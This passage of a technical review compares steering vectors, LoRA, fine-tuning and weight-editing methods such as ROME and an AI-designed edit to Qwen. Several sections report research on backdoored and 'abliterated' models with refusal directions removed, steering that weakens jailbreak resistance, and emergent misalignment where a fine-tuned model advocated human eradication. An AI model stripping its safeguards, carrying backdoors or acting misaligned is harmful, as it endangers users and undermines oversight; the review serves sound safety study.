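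On AxBench, every steering method that exceeded 51% of prompting's score learned its intervention by gradient descent. If these hybrids of steering and training are counted as steering, steering has caught up with prompting on this test. Other steering methods have reached half of prompting's score on AxBench's narrow concepts and have roughly matched prompting on broad traits.

The LoRA column makes steering look better than it should. LoRA reached only 56% of prompting's score, which suggests that this is a poor task for fine-tuning. It is easy to prompt a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and developers usually fine-tune for behaviour that is hard to get by prompting. LoRA also had only 72 example answers per concept. Training with the RePS objective raised LoRA's score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.641 to 0.793, which cuts the lead of Heyman and Vandeputte's method on that model from 36%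 to 10%. On Gemma 2 9B, the same change raised LoRA's score only to 0.631. These scores do not yet show that steering matches well-tuned fine-tuning on a task for which a developer would choose fine-tuning.

The largest models in these studies have 32 billion parameters, and most of the scores come from models with 2 to 9 billion. In Bao and colleagues' test, prompting's score rose greatly between Gemma 2 2B and 9B and then stopped rising. Three models are too few to show whether that plateau continues in much larger ones, or whether it results from the choice of concepts and judge.

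In Bao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o mini both wrote the training answers and graded the results. A method that learns from those answers may pick up habits that GPT-4o mini scores highly, an advantage that prompting doesn't have. The judge also makes obvious mistakes. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma towards ornithology and asked for the history of Walt Disney, Gemma described him as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches, but the judge gave the answer 0 for including the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give some higher marks than GPT-4o mini did, but the trial showed no clear bias.

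Reusing one benchmark adds further uncertainty. Bao and colleagues, like Heyman and Vandeputte, copied most of their baseline scores from earlier papers, so they did not run all the methods side by side. That matters for a lead of 1% or 4%, but hardly for the rise from 30% to 84% of prompting's score. Researchers have also spent nearly two years adjusting their methods to the same kind of concept, on the same two Gemma models. The benchmarks cover only single replies with one target each, and AxBench's original test limited replies to 128 tokens. Neither benchmark includes the long conversations in which Lampinen and colleagues saw a direction's meaning reverse.

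## Side effects, reliability and running costs

Broad tests provide little evidence that steering has fewer side effects than training, although training also has serious ones. Advocates of steering expect fewer because a vector targets one concept and leaves the weights unchanged. AxBench and SteerEval barely test for side effects. They check whether a steered answer is fluent and follows its instruction, but a model could pass both checks while getting worse at arithmetic or easier to trick into harmful answers.

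### Prompts, LoRA and steering on the same tests

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. The targets were 500 concepts of the kind AxBench uses. Besides scoring how clearly an answer expresses the concept, they tracked eleven possible side effects, among them changes in general knowledge, maths, social bias, needless refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. They combined these into one number:

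damage = average over the 11 measures of (score before − score after) / range of the measure

The sign flips for measures where a lower score is better. A damage of 0.10 means the model lost, on average, 10% of each measure's range.

Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method, which outscored prompting on AxBench, raised concept expression on the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2 and scored 0.12 for damage. No steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also doing more damage. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings of the eleven measures to check whether this result depended on counting them equally. The result held for more than 99% of the weightings. When the weightings favoured only a few measures, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger, so a developer who cares about one or two abilities might still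 find a steering method that suits them better than prompting.

The table gives some of the results for Gemma 2 2B in English, all on scales from 0 to 2. The last column shows the average share of each method's overall gain that remained when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
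| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| Learned copy of prompting, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

LoRA beat the RePS vector in every column. Full fine-tuning, LoReFT and the learned copy of prompting all expressed the concept more strongly than LoRA, but they also reduced relevance and fluency more. Difference of means reduced fluency about nine times as much as LoRA did, with less than a third of the effect. Full fine-tuning reduced relevance the most, perhaps because 72 example answers are too few for adjusting every weight. On this evidence, the choice of method matters more than whether it acts on weights or activations.

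Weak steering sometimes improved a model's other abilities. On the 2B model, some vectors raised scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and reversing their direction eliminated the gain or turned it into a loss. The added concept therefore seems to interact with the ability being tested, which makes side effects hard to predict from the concept's name.

### Pushing harder

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including double spacing, narcissism and talking like Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they built a steering vector from the difference of means over 200 examples at layer 15 and tried coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores rose with the coefficient at first, peaked, usually at a low or moderate value, and then fell as the text broke down. Coherence and relevance declined from the start, so the text had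 already lost some quality at the coefficient that best expressed the trait.

Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance. Prompted answers scored about 88 for coherence, and the two prompted models scored 79 and 82 for relevance. These averages probably exaggerate the damage a careful developer would see, because the trials included steering strengths that nobody would choose for a product.

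How well steering worked depended heavily on the type of behaviour. It slightly beat prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 to 69.4). On public figures it scored 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak argue that a vector can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply biographical facts about someone like Marie Curie.

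The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict which steering vectors would work. Its correlation with steering quality was −0.05, so a developer has to build each vector and test it.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Those tests have to include written answers. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether steering could switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger appears in its input. The concern was "abliterated" models, open models from which somebody has removed the direction that produces refusals. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their name, and whoever altered the weights could also have added a backdoor.

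The researchers worked with 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor would not normally know the trigger.

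Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A model may give the right option the highest probability even when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. Five of Yang and colleagues' eleven measures use the probabilities of listed answers, so their damage scores may be too low.

Tests of the intended effect can be as misleading. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduces a published removal method on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B. The usual score, attack success rate, measures only whether the model still produces one exact sentence. If the backdoor makes the model answer "I am sorry" and the treated model answers "We are sorry", the backdoor counts as removed.

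### What training damages

The best-known side effect of training is emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated subjects. Researchers discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then advocated human eradication in conversations that weren't about programming. Others have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice and on reward hacking in harmless tasks. It has also appeared after training on examples that look innocent individually, so reading the training data is not a sufficient safeguard.

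Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies measure misalignment badly. Many use fewer than ten questions, and a judge model can wrongly rate a damaged model as malicious. They count bad behaviour as misalignment only if it results from the fine-tuning, appears in both prompts and content outside the training subject, and is not just a loss of ability. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had got worse.

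For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so fine-tuning itself did not cause it in these runs. A developer who has good answers to train on therefore faces much less risk.

Even when the answers in its new examples are sound, fine-tuning can make a model forget things those examples never mention. Safety training is especially easy to lose. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. One remedy, SafeLoRA, compares the weights of an aligned and an unaligned version of the model to find the part of weight space that matters for safety. It then projects the LoRA's update onto that part wherever the update differs too much from it.

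Steering weakens safeguards too. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors built from harmless data to make a model more useful also made it easier to jailbreak. According to *The Rogue Scalpel*, even steering in random directions can make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* directly compared steering with fine-tuning as causes of emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B on insecure code and turned the resulting shift in activations into a steering vector. With this vector added, the original model gave harmful answers more often overall than the fine-tuned model did. Its answers were also more coherent and contained less stray code, which would make them more useful to an attacker. But the comparison is uneven because the main experiments added the vector at three times the size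 of the shift that fine-tuning had caused. The experiments show that a vector can carry emergent misalignment from one model to another, but not that steering is more dangerous than fine-tuning when both have the same effect on the target.

Intervening on a model's internals can also reduce this side effect of training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero and improved coherence. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the original directions from the gradient instead of the activations had no effect, which is consistent with McGrath's failure to keep out the pirate voice that way.

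Repair after training is less complete. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. An honesty vector taken from the original model lowered that rate and made the fine-tuned model more honest than the original on one test, but only partly restored its average alignment score.

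### Adding vectors together

Many plans for steering, such as Geiger's suggestion of moving some of a thousand instructions out of the prompt, depend on using several vectors at once. These plans assume that a model represents two concepts together by adding their directions, and that a longer vector along one direction means more of the same concept. Hewitt takes both assumptions from a 2024 note by Chris Olah.

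A longer vector need not mean more of the same concept. In one of Hewitt's experiments, a single vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In the other, the sum of two vectors steered for an unrelated task, so adding directions need not combine their concepts. Hewitt trained all these vectors by gradient descent to make the desired answers likely, with a penalty for changing the model's output more than necessary. One task was to write in a negative tone, for example about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

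One objection to the counterexamples is that gradient descent may have found strange vectors that no ordinary method would produce. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is strange too, and that vectors from gradient descent steer better. He challenges anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely enough to rule out the counterexamples. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't establish how often vectors built for ordinary purposes interfere with each other. Hewitt cites two studies that had trouble steering for several concepts at once, though both also proposed ways to do it better.

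Developers who combine vectors therefore have to do more testing. Twenty vectors form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, and testing that each vector works alone doesn't guarantee that any of these is safe. Training avoids part of this problem, because a developer can put examples of all twenty behaviours into one run and the algorithm then corrects the combined result. LoRAs that are trained separately and then added together don't have this advantage.

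Adjusting a vector's strength is also a less dependable form of control than it looks. If a vector works at a coefficient of 4, its effect at 8 still has to be tested. Bas and Novak's declining curves show the same problem with ordinary vectors.

Despite Hewitt's result, adding a vector often works, as do simple probes, and some directions may behave just as Olah described. A single vector remains a reasonable tool at the strength and on the kinds of input it was tested with. Using it on new kinds of input is riskier. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many different directions can produce the same behaviour in a test. The one a developer finds may rely on a fragile correlation that breaks when the inputs change or the model is updated.

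### What each method needs

Steering can require very little data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that vectors for refusal and other safety-related behaviours, each trained by gradient descent on one example, worked on many other inputs. Bas and Novak found that about ten examples were enough to find the direction using difference of means, while a hundred or more allowed stronger steering before the text broke down.

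Yang and colleagues tested how much of its full effect each method kept with fewer examples. Difference of means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share with only a few, whereas LoRA and the learned copy of prompting needed more. But difference of means has a small effect even with all the examples, and HyperSteer first has to train its second network on many other concepts.

Steering adds a tiny delay to each request. A 9-billion-parameter model performs about 18 billion arithmetic operations per token, and adding a steering vector at one layer takes only a few thousand more. A merged LoRA adds none. Adding 100 tokens to the prompt adds about 1.8 trillion operations to every request, unless the provider stores the processed prompt and reuses it.

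LoRA is easier to deploy than steering. Popular serving programs such as vLLM can load a different LoRA for each request, and some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models to customers who never see the weights. Steering requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model. A fixed vector has the same effect as a changed bias, so a developer could in principle store it with the weights. But the layers of Llama and Gemma models normally have no biases, so the developer would have to change the model's code. Vectors that act only on certain tokens need code that runs during every request.

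A developer who switches models can usually keep the same prompt, but LoRAs and steering vectors are made for a specific model. Vectors have some advantage over LoRAs if the new model is closely related to the old one. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reuses one safety direction across many fine-tuned versions of the same base model, without further training. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues trained a mapping between the activations of two models in the same family and reported that 96% of steering vectors transferred. However, their models had been fine-tuned on identical backdoor data, which makes this an easy case. Researchers have studied transfer between different architectures much less.

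### When does a search cost more than a LoRA?

Yang and colleagues' settings allow a rough comparison of compute use. The comparison assumes that every example and every test answer is 200 tokens long, and that the developer already knows good training settings for the LoRA and which layer to steer. One unit is the compute needed to run 200 tokens through the model once. A LoRA training step takes about two units per example, one to process the text and one to pass the error back.

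| Step | LoRA | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 72 answers × 24 passes × 2 = 3,456 | 144 answers × 1 pass = 144 |
| Find the strength | none | 14 strengths × 10 test answers = 140 |
| Total units | 3,456 | 284 |

The vector takes about one-twelfth as much compute as the LoRA. If the developer doesn't know the best layer and searches L layers, the vector takes 144 + 140L units, which equals the LoRA's total at about 24 layers. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so searching all of them would take more compute than the LoRA run. Generating answers one token at a time also uses a chip less efficiently than training does. If each test answer takes five times as much chip time per unit, the break-even falls to about five layers. A LoRA that needed only three passes through its data would lower the break-even to two layers, even if generating answers used the chip as efficiently as training.

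Once tests for side effects are included, a vector can take more work than a LoRA. Yang and colleagues' full set of tests takes roughly 470 units per setting, if the longest answers count as five units each. A LoRA has only one setting to test. A developer who runs every test at eight strengths of a vector uses about as many units as building and testing the LoRA would take, and testing all 14 strengths uses about 1.7 times as many. Choosing a strength with the short test and running the full set once takes fewer units, but the developer may then find that a lower strength would have been a better compromise.

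The method with the 12-fold saving expressed concepts less than a third as strongly as LoRA in these tests. A RePS vector comes much closer to LoRA's effect, but training it takes 18 passes over all 144 answers, which cancels most or all of the saving.

The difference in cost is trivial for a model of this size. On Gemma 2 9B, the LoRA run takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or a little over a minute on one data-centre chip. At $3 an hour, that costs about 6 cents, compared with half a cent for the vector. But the search also needs a judge to give 420 marks, three for each test answer. At a hundredth of a cent each, the marks add about 4 cents, which reduces the saving to less than 2 cents per vector. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, one extra hour spent making the serving software accept steering cancels the saving on more than 5,000 vectors.

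## Editing facts and improving skills by changing weights directly

An edit to the weights competes with fine-tuning more directly than a steering vector does, because it stays in place without being reapplied and adds no computation to each request. Tests have mostly gone against the idea that interpretability is ideal for correcting an outdated fact, which rested on the reasoning that if a model keeps the fact in one place, changing that place should be enough. On large batches of facts, well-run fine-tuning has outperformed the specialised editors, and the best-known edits to skills have mainly let a model use ability it already had.

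### How ROME rewrites one fact

Most later fact editors build on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME is a locate-then-edit method. The researchers first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

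1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers save all its activations.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", after which the model usually fails to answer "Seattle".
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation matters for recalling the fact.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

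ROME then treats one weight matrix in such an MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of activations inside the MLP when the model reads the subject, and the value Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream in response. To change a fact, ROME makes the subject's key k\* produce a new value v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how strongly ordinary text uses each part of the key. It directs the change towards parts that other subjects seldom use.

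A toy example with two-number keys and values shows the effect. Suppose the first key entry is active for many Seattle landmarks and the second mainly for the Space Needle. The two value entries stand for Seattle and Paris. Let W have the rows (3, 2) and (0, 0), let k\* be (1, 1), and let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Before the edit, Wk\* = (5, 0), which means Seattle. The edit should change this to (0, 5), which means Paris.

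Here C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), and its product with k\* is 1.25, so Λ = (−5, 5) / 1.25 = (−4, 4). The update adds the rows (−1, −4) and (1, 4), which gives Ŵ the rows (2, −2) and (1, 4). The Space Needle's key now produces (0, 5), or Paris. Another landmark's key, (1, 0), produced (3, 0) before the update and now produces (2, 1), which still favors Seattle. If the update had ignored C, that key would have produced (0.5, 2.5), which favors Paris.

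ROME finds k\* by averaging the activations for the subject's name when it follows each of 50 short random texts. It finds v\* by using gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". ROME therefore uses causal tracing to choose where to make the change, but fits the change itself to a desired output. This puts it near the middle of the scale between identification and training, close to fine-tuning only selected attention heads.

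ROME's lead over plain fine-tuning was narrow from the start. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for fine-tuning one layer. ROME did better on a harder test with deliberately false facts, where its edits carried over to rephrased questions and left other subjects unchanged, while the fine-tuning baselines of 2022 achieved only one or the other.

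### From one fact to thousands

A product that needs editing usually needs more than one correction. MEMIT, which the same group published later in 2022, solves for many keys and values together and spreads the changes over several middle layers. It could insert thousands of facts at once into GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

AlphaEdit (2024) tries to protect everything else the model knows. It looks for directions in the space of keys that the existing facts hardly use, and confines the update to them. Let K₀ hold the keys to preserve, and let P be a projection that removes them, so that PK₀ = 0. An update Δ then becomes ΔP, and

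(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

An exact projection leaves the outputs for the preserved keys unchanged. With real models the projection is only approximate, because a large sample of text uses nearly every direction a little. Adding the projection step still improved earlier locate-then-edit methods by more than a third on average, on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### A successful edit doesn't show where the fact was

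A working edit does not prove that the researchers found where the model stores the fact. On GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on causal tracing averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) compared the tracing result for each fact with how well edits at different layers worked. When the aim was to replace a true answer with a false one, tracing gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit. Tracing was related to success for one of the other kinds of edit they tried, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better, because some layers take edits well whatever the fact.

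The structure of the residual stream makes this less surprising. Every layer adds to the same running sum, so an edit only has to add enough "Paris" at some layer to outweigh "Seattle", without removing the original "Seattle". Meng and colleagues had conjectured that a model could store a fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers.

People who use ROME don't always locate where the model stores a fact first. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests editors on a model's moral judgements, applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at a software library's default layer and skipped causal tracing. Used this way, ROME is a fixed procedure for making a small weight update. The procedure came from interpretability research done once, years earlier, and given the evidence from Hase and colleagues, that research may not be why it works.

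Research on neurons in November 2026 shows in more detail why facts are hard to edit. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's Fellows program, traced facts through Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model recalls them by several paths at once, spread over many neurons. But the neurons on those paths generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can interpret them. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and had used neurons to trace a model's computation.

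Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This may help explain the result from Hase and colleagues, since an addition that means "Paris" at one layer will mean much the same at another. This consistency makes it easier to understand how a model recalls a fact, but it makes precise editing harder, because there is no single entry to correct, and removing the fact harder still.

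### Edited models in realistic use

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested fact-editing methods on open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured a success rate of 38.5%. Earlier papers had reported 96.8%, which made fact editing look nearly solved.

Most of the difference came from a testing practice called teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct tokens before it. If the new answer is "Notre-Dame de Paris", the model gets the correct first token before it predicts the second, even if it would have started with the wrong word. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it misses any contradiction the model would have added afterward. In realistic generation, the model writes the whole answer by continuing from its own words, as it would for a user.

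Edits also interfere with one another. In the toy example, changing one landmark moved another from (3, 0) to (2, 1). A second change of the same size would move it to (1, 2), which means Paris, although nobody edited that landmark. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli measured this interference in real models in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). As they applied ROME and MEMIT edits one after another, the model slowly lost earlier edits and some of its general ability, then collapsed abruptly. *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that current editors failed drastically after 1,000 successive edits, which is not many for a model that serves millions of people and goes out of date every day.

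AlphaEdit's projection slows this kind of damage but can't solve the underlying problem. Every new fact uses up some of the room the projection needs, and an edit must do more than produce the right value for one key to work in realistic generation.

### Fine-tuning with its usual settings

For years, papers on editing reported that fine-tuning did badly. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), which shares authors with the *Mirage* paper, argues that it did badly because of how editing researchers had applied it. They had trained the model on the first fact until it was learned, then on the second, and so on, without ever going back. By the thousandth fact, the training had overwritten many of the early ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times in small batches, so each update has to suit many facts at once.

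Restoring this ordinary procedure improved fine-tuning substantially. The researchers then tested which part of the network was best to train, instead of copying the location used in earlier editing papers. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, beat the leading editing methods by large margins. It handled 100,000 edits and worked on models of up to 72 billion parameters, both about ten times larger than in earlier work, without reducing the models' general ability.

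LocFT-BF trains only a chosen part of the model, so it still relies on the idea that it matters which weights are changed. But its developers chose that part by trying alternatives and measuring the results, without explaining what the weights there represent. Under the definition of interpretability-based control used so far, the method counts as a success for training.

The comparison favors fine-tuning in one respect, because it makes all the facts available at once and fine-tuning needs to go through them several times. If corrections arrive one at a time over several months, the developer has to keep the old ones and train on them again with each new batch. That isn't hard for a laboratory, which already has the data and the machines. Editing methods keep an advantage when someone needs a single permanent change within seconds, though a provider can also put a single correction in the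 prompt. Editing seems unlikely to have a large niche between fine-tuning and prompting.

### Steering vectors that learn to reason

Laboratories spend much more effort on skills such as mathematics and programming than on individual facts, and they rely on reinforcement learning to train those skills. A small intervention that produced the same skills would therefore matter more for the forecast than one that edits facts. In 2025, Sinii and colleagues added a trainable steering vector to every layer of a model, froze all the weights, and trained only the vectors by reinforcement learning. The resulting models performed as well as fully fine-tuned ones. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B has 28 layers and each vector has 3,584 numbers, so the method trains about 100,000 numbers, compared with more than 7 billion in the full model.

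Training the vectors works the same way as training the whole model. For each maths problem, the model writes 16 answers, an automatic checker marks them, and gradient descent changes the vectors to make the better answers more likely. Each step uses 128 problems, or 2,048 answers. The vectors save memory and storage, but the model still has to write all those answers, which takes more compute than any other part of reinforcement learning.

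In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) then trained such vectors one at a time in Qwen 2.5 Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to see what they do. In most layers, a single vector improved performance, but none matched the full set.

In the Qwen model, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training, mainly by making answers more likely to begin with the word "To". Putting "To" at the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. When Llama always chose its most probable next token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector keeps influencing the answer after the first word, when this no longer helps.

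A vector one layer earlier did more. It made Qwen write "calculations" where it would have written "solution", which may have kept it from ending too early. It also encouraged line breaks and Python comment markers, which often come just before a block of maths. The vectors' direction mattered. At two middle layers, the researchers trained new vectors constrained to be at right angles to the originals, and these performed worse.

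Vectors trained on one model also work to some degree in related models. Those trained on the base Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Transfer between the larger models was less consistent, and vectors from Qwen 2.5 Math 7B made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse.

These results are impressive as compression, but they aren't evidence that 100,000 numbers contain much mathematics. A model that improves by 10 points when its answer starts with "To" already had the mathematical ability but wasn't using it reliably. The method also counts as training, because reinforcement learning fitted the vectors to rewards and researchers only worked out afterwards what the vectors do.

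### What GPT-6 Astra changed in Qwen

In November 2026, an edit to a small model's skills became widely known because another AI model had designed it without gradient descent. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths. Astra had practice problems and access to the weights through Python, and it could run the model up to 50 times, on hundreds of examples each time.

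The edit changed 0.016% of the weights. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. Astra had only been asked to improve maths, but the share of instructions followed on another test, IFEval, also tripled to 62.3%.

Qwen's own documentation warns that this model tends to get stuck in loops, repeating the same lines until it runs out of room. According to ZhiW, the pen name of Zhi Wang of UC San Diego, who analysed the edit with three colleagues, the prompt to Astra mentioned looping as a possible problem but gave no method for fixing it. Barry (2026) reconstructs the method in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*:

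1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text reasons productively and the other repeats itself.
2. It averaged Qwen's activations over each kind of text at one layer and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the loop direction, u.
3. It edited the output matrix W of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. Each column w of this matrix is a vector that the MLP can add to the residual stream. Astra changed a column by

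w → w − α(u · w)u

The term u · w measures how strongly the column pushes towards looping. With α = 1, that push disappears. With α = 6, a push of +1 becomes −5, so the column pushes away from loops. On practice problems, the original model scored about 9%. Removing the push from every column raised this to 33%, and α = 3 raised it to 48%. The same edit with a random direction gave only 12.5%. The final edit used α = 6 on the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to looping, and it scored 55%.

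Step 2 is a difference of means, and the San Diego analysis shows that the rest is steering too. Write v for the list of amounts by which the edit changes each column along u, and h for the activations inside the MLP. The edited layer then computes

(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v · h)u

This is the old output plus a push along the fixed direction u. The size of the push, v · h, depends on what the model is processing, so the update is a form of context-dependent steering, much like Heyman and Vandeputte's method. ROME's update has the same form. It adds a fixed vector in proportion to how well the current activations match the subject's key, so a ROME edit about the Space Needle is roughly a steering vector that is added when the model processes that subject.

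An edit written this way is easy to improve. ZhiW's group trained the vector v, which they call a sensing vector, and got a more effective edit with the same direction u. Barry found v without training. He labelled tokens in Qwen's own output as looping or productive, then used a standard optimisation program to find the smallest v that pushes hard on looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones. This took a couple of runs of about a minute each, whereas Astra had spent about 8 hours choosing columns and strengths. Barry also tried a loop direction found with the help of a simple repetition detector, so that no language model was involved. His scores, in percent, come from his own rerun of all four versions.

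| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Barry's program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Barry's program, direction from the detector | 16,271 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

Astra's direction did slightly better on the two maths tests than the direction from real output. This fits a San Diego finding that short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real attempts. Using invented texts was probably Astra's most useful idea.

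Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that Astra spent 20.3 hours on the tiny edit, using 158 conversational turns and 80 Python runs. Of those hours, 4.7 were spent waiting for a service to come back, and about half of the total time came after Astra had settled on the edit. Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that people may misunderstand the result. Astra read raw weights directly in other experiments, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights, but in the Qwen experiment it wrote programs and ran the model, as a human engineer would.

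### New ability or a removed fault

The edit removed a fault that had kept Qwen from finishing most of its answers. Before the edit, 93% of its answers on MATH-500 hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, and afterwards 33% did. A model that gets cut off in 93% of its answers will score badly however much maths it knows, so the original score of 7.9% is a poor measure of its ability.

The results of a simpler remedy, changing the model's settings, support this reading. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) describes an audit by Carlos Toledo, who ran the unedited model with its reasoning mode off and other settings that the manufacturer recommends. It scored 44% on MATH-500, so changing the settings was enough to get most of the apparent sixfold improvement. Because the test conditions differed, the remaining four-point difference doesn't measure how much the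 edit itself helps.

As a check, Takehi and colleagues tested Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. With the same kind of help, Astra raised the model's maths score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. They accept that their edits can remove an obstacle but did not add an ability the model lacked.

The size of the gain may also depend on luck. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that Astra made only one attempt for each budget, and that more resources didn't always help. With 25 runs of the model, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, and the score for following instructions was lower than with 10 runs. Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with other settings for generating text or with a standard method of removing a direction. Franzen notes that they also did not establish that direct editing beats conventional training in speed, cost or effectiveness, which is what a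 developer choosing between the two most needs to know.

Fine-tuning also often works by bringing out what is already there. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their originals, neuron by neuron, and found that fine-tuning had reused functions from the original training. The models they studied had learned backdoors or broad misalignment, so this may not hold for every skill. Still, it means the two families differ only in degree when the target is close to something the model can already do. For more distant targets, training has the advantage because it is also how the model acquired its functions.

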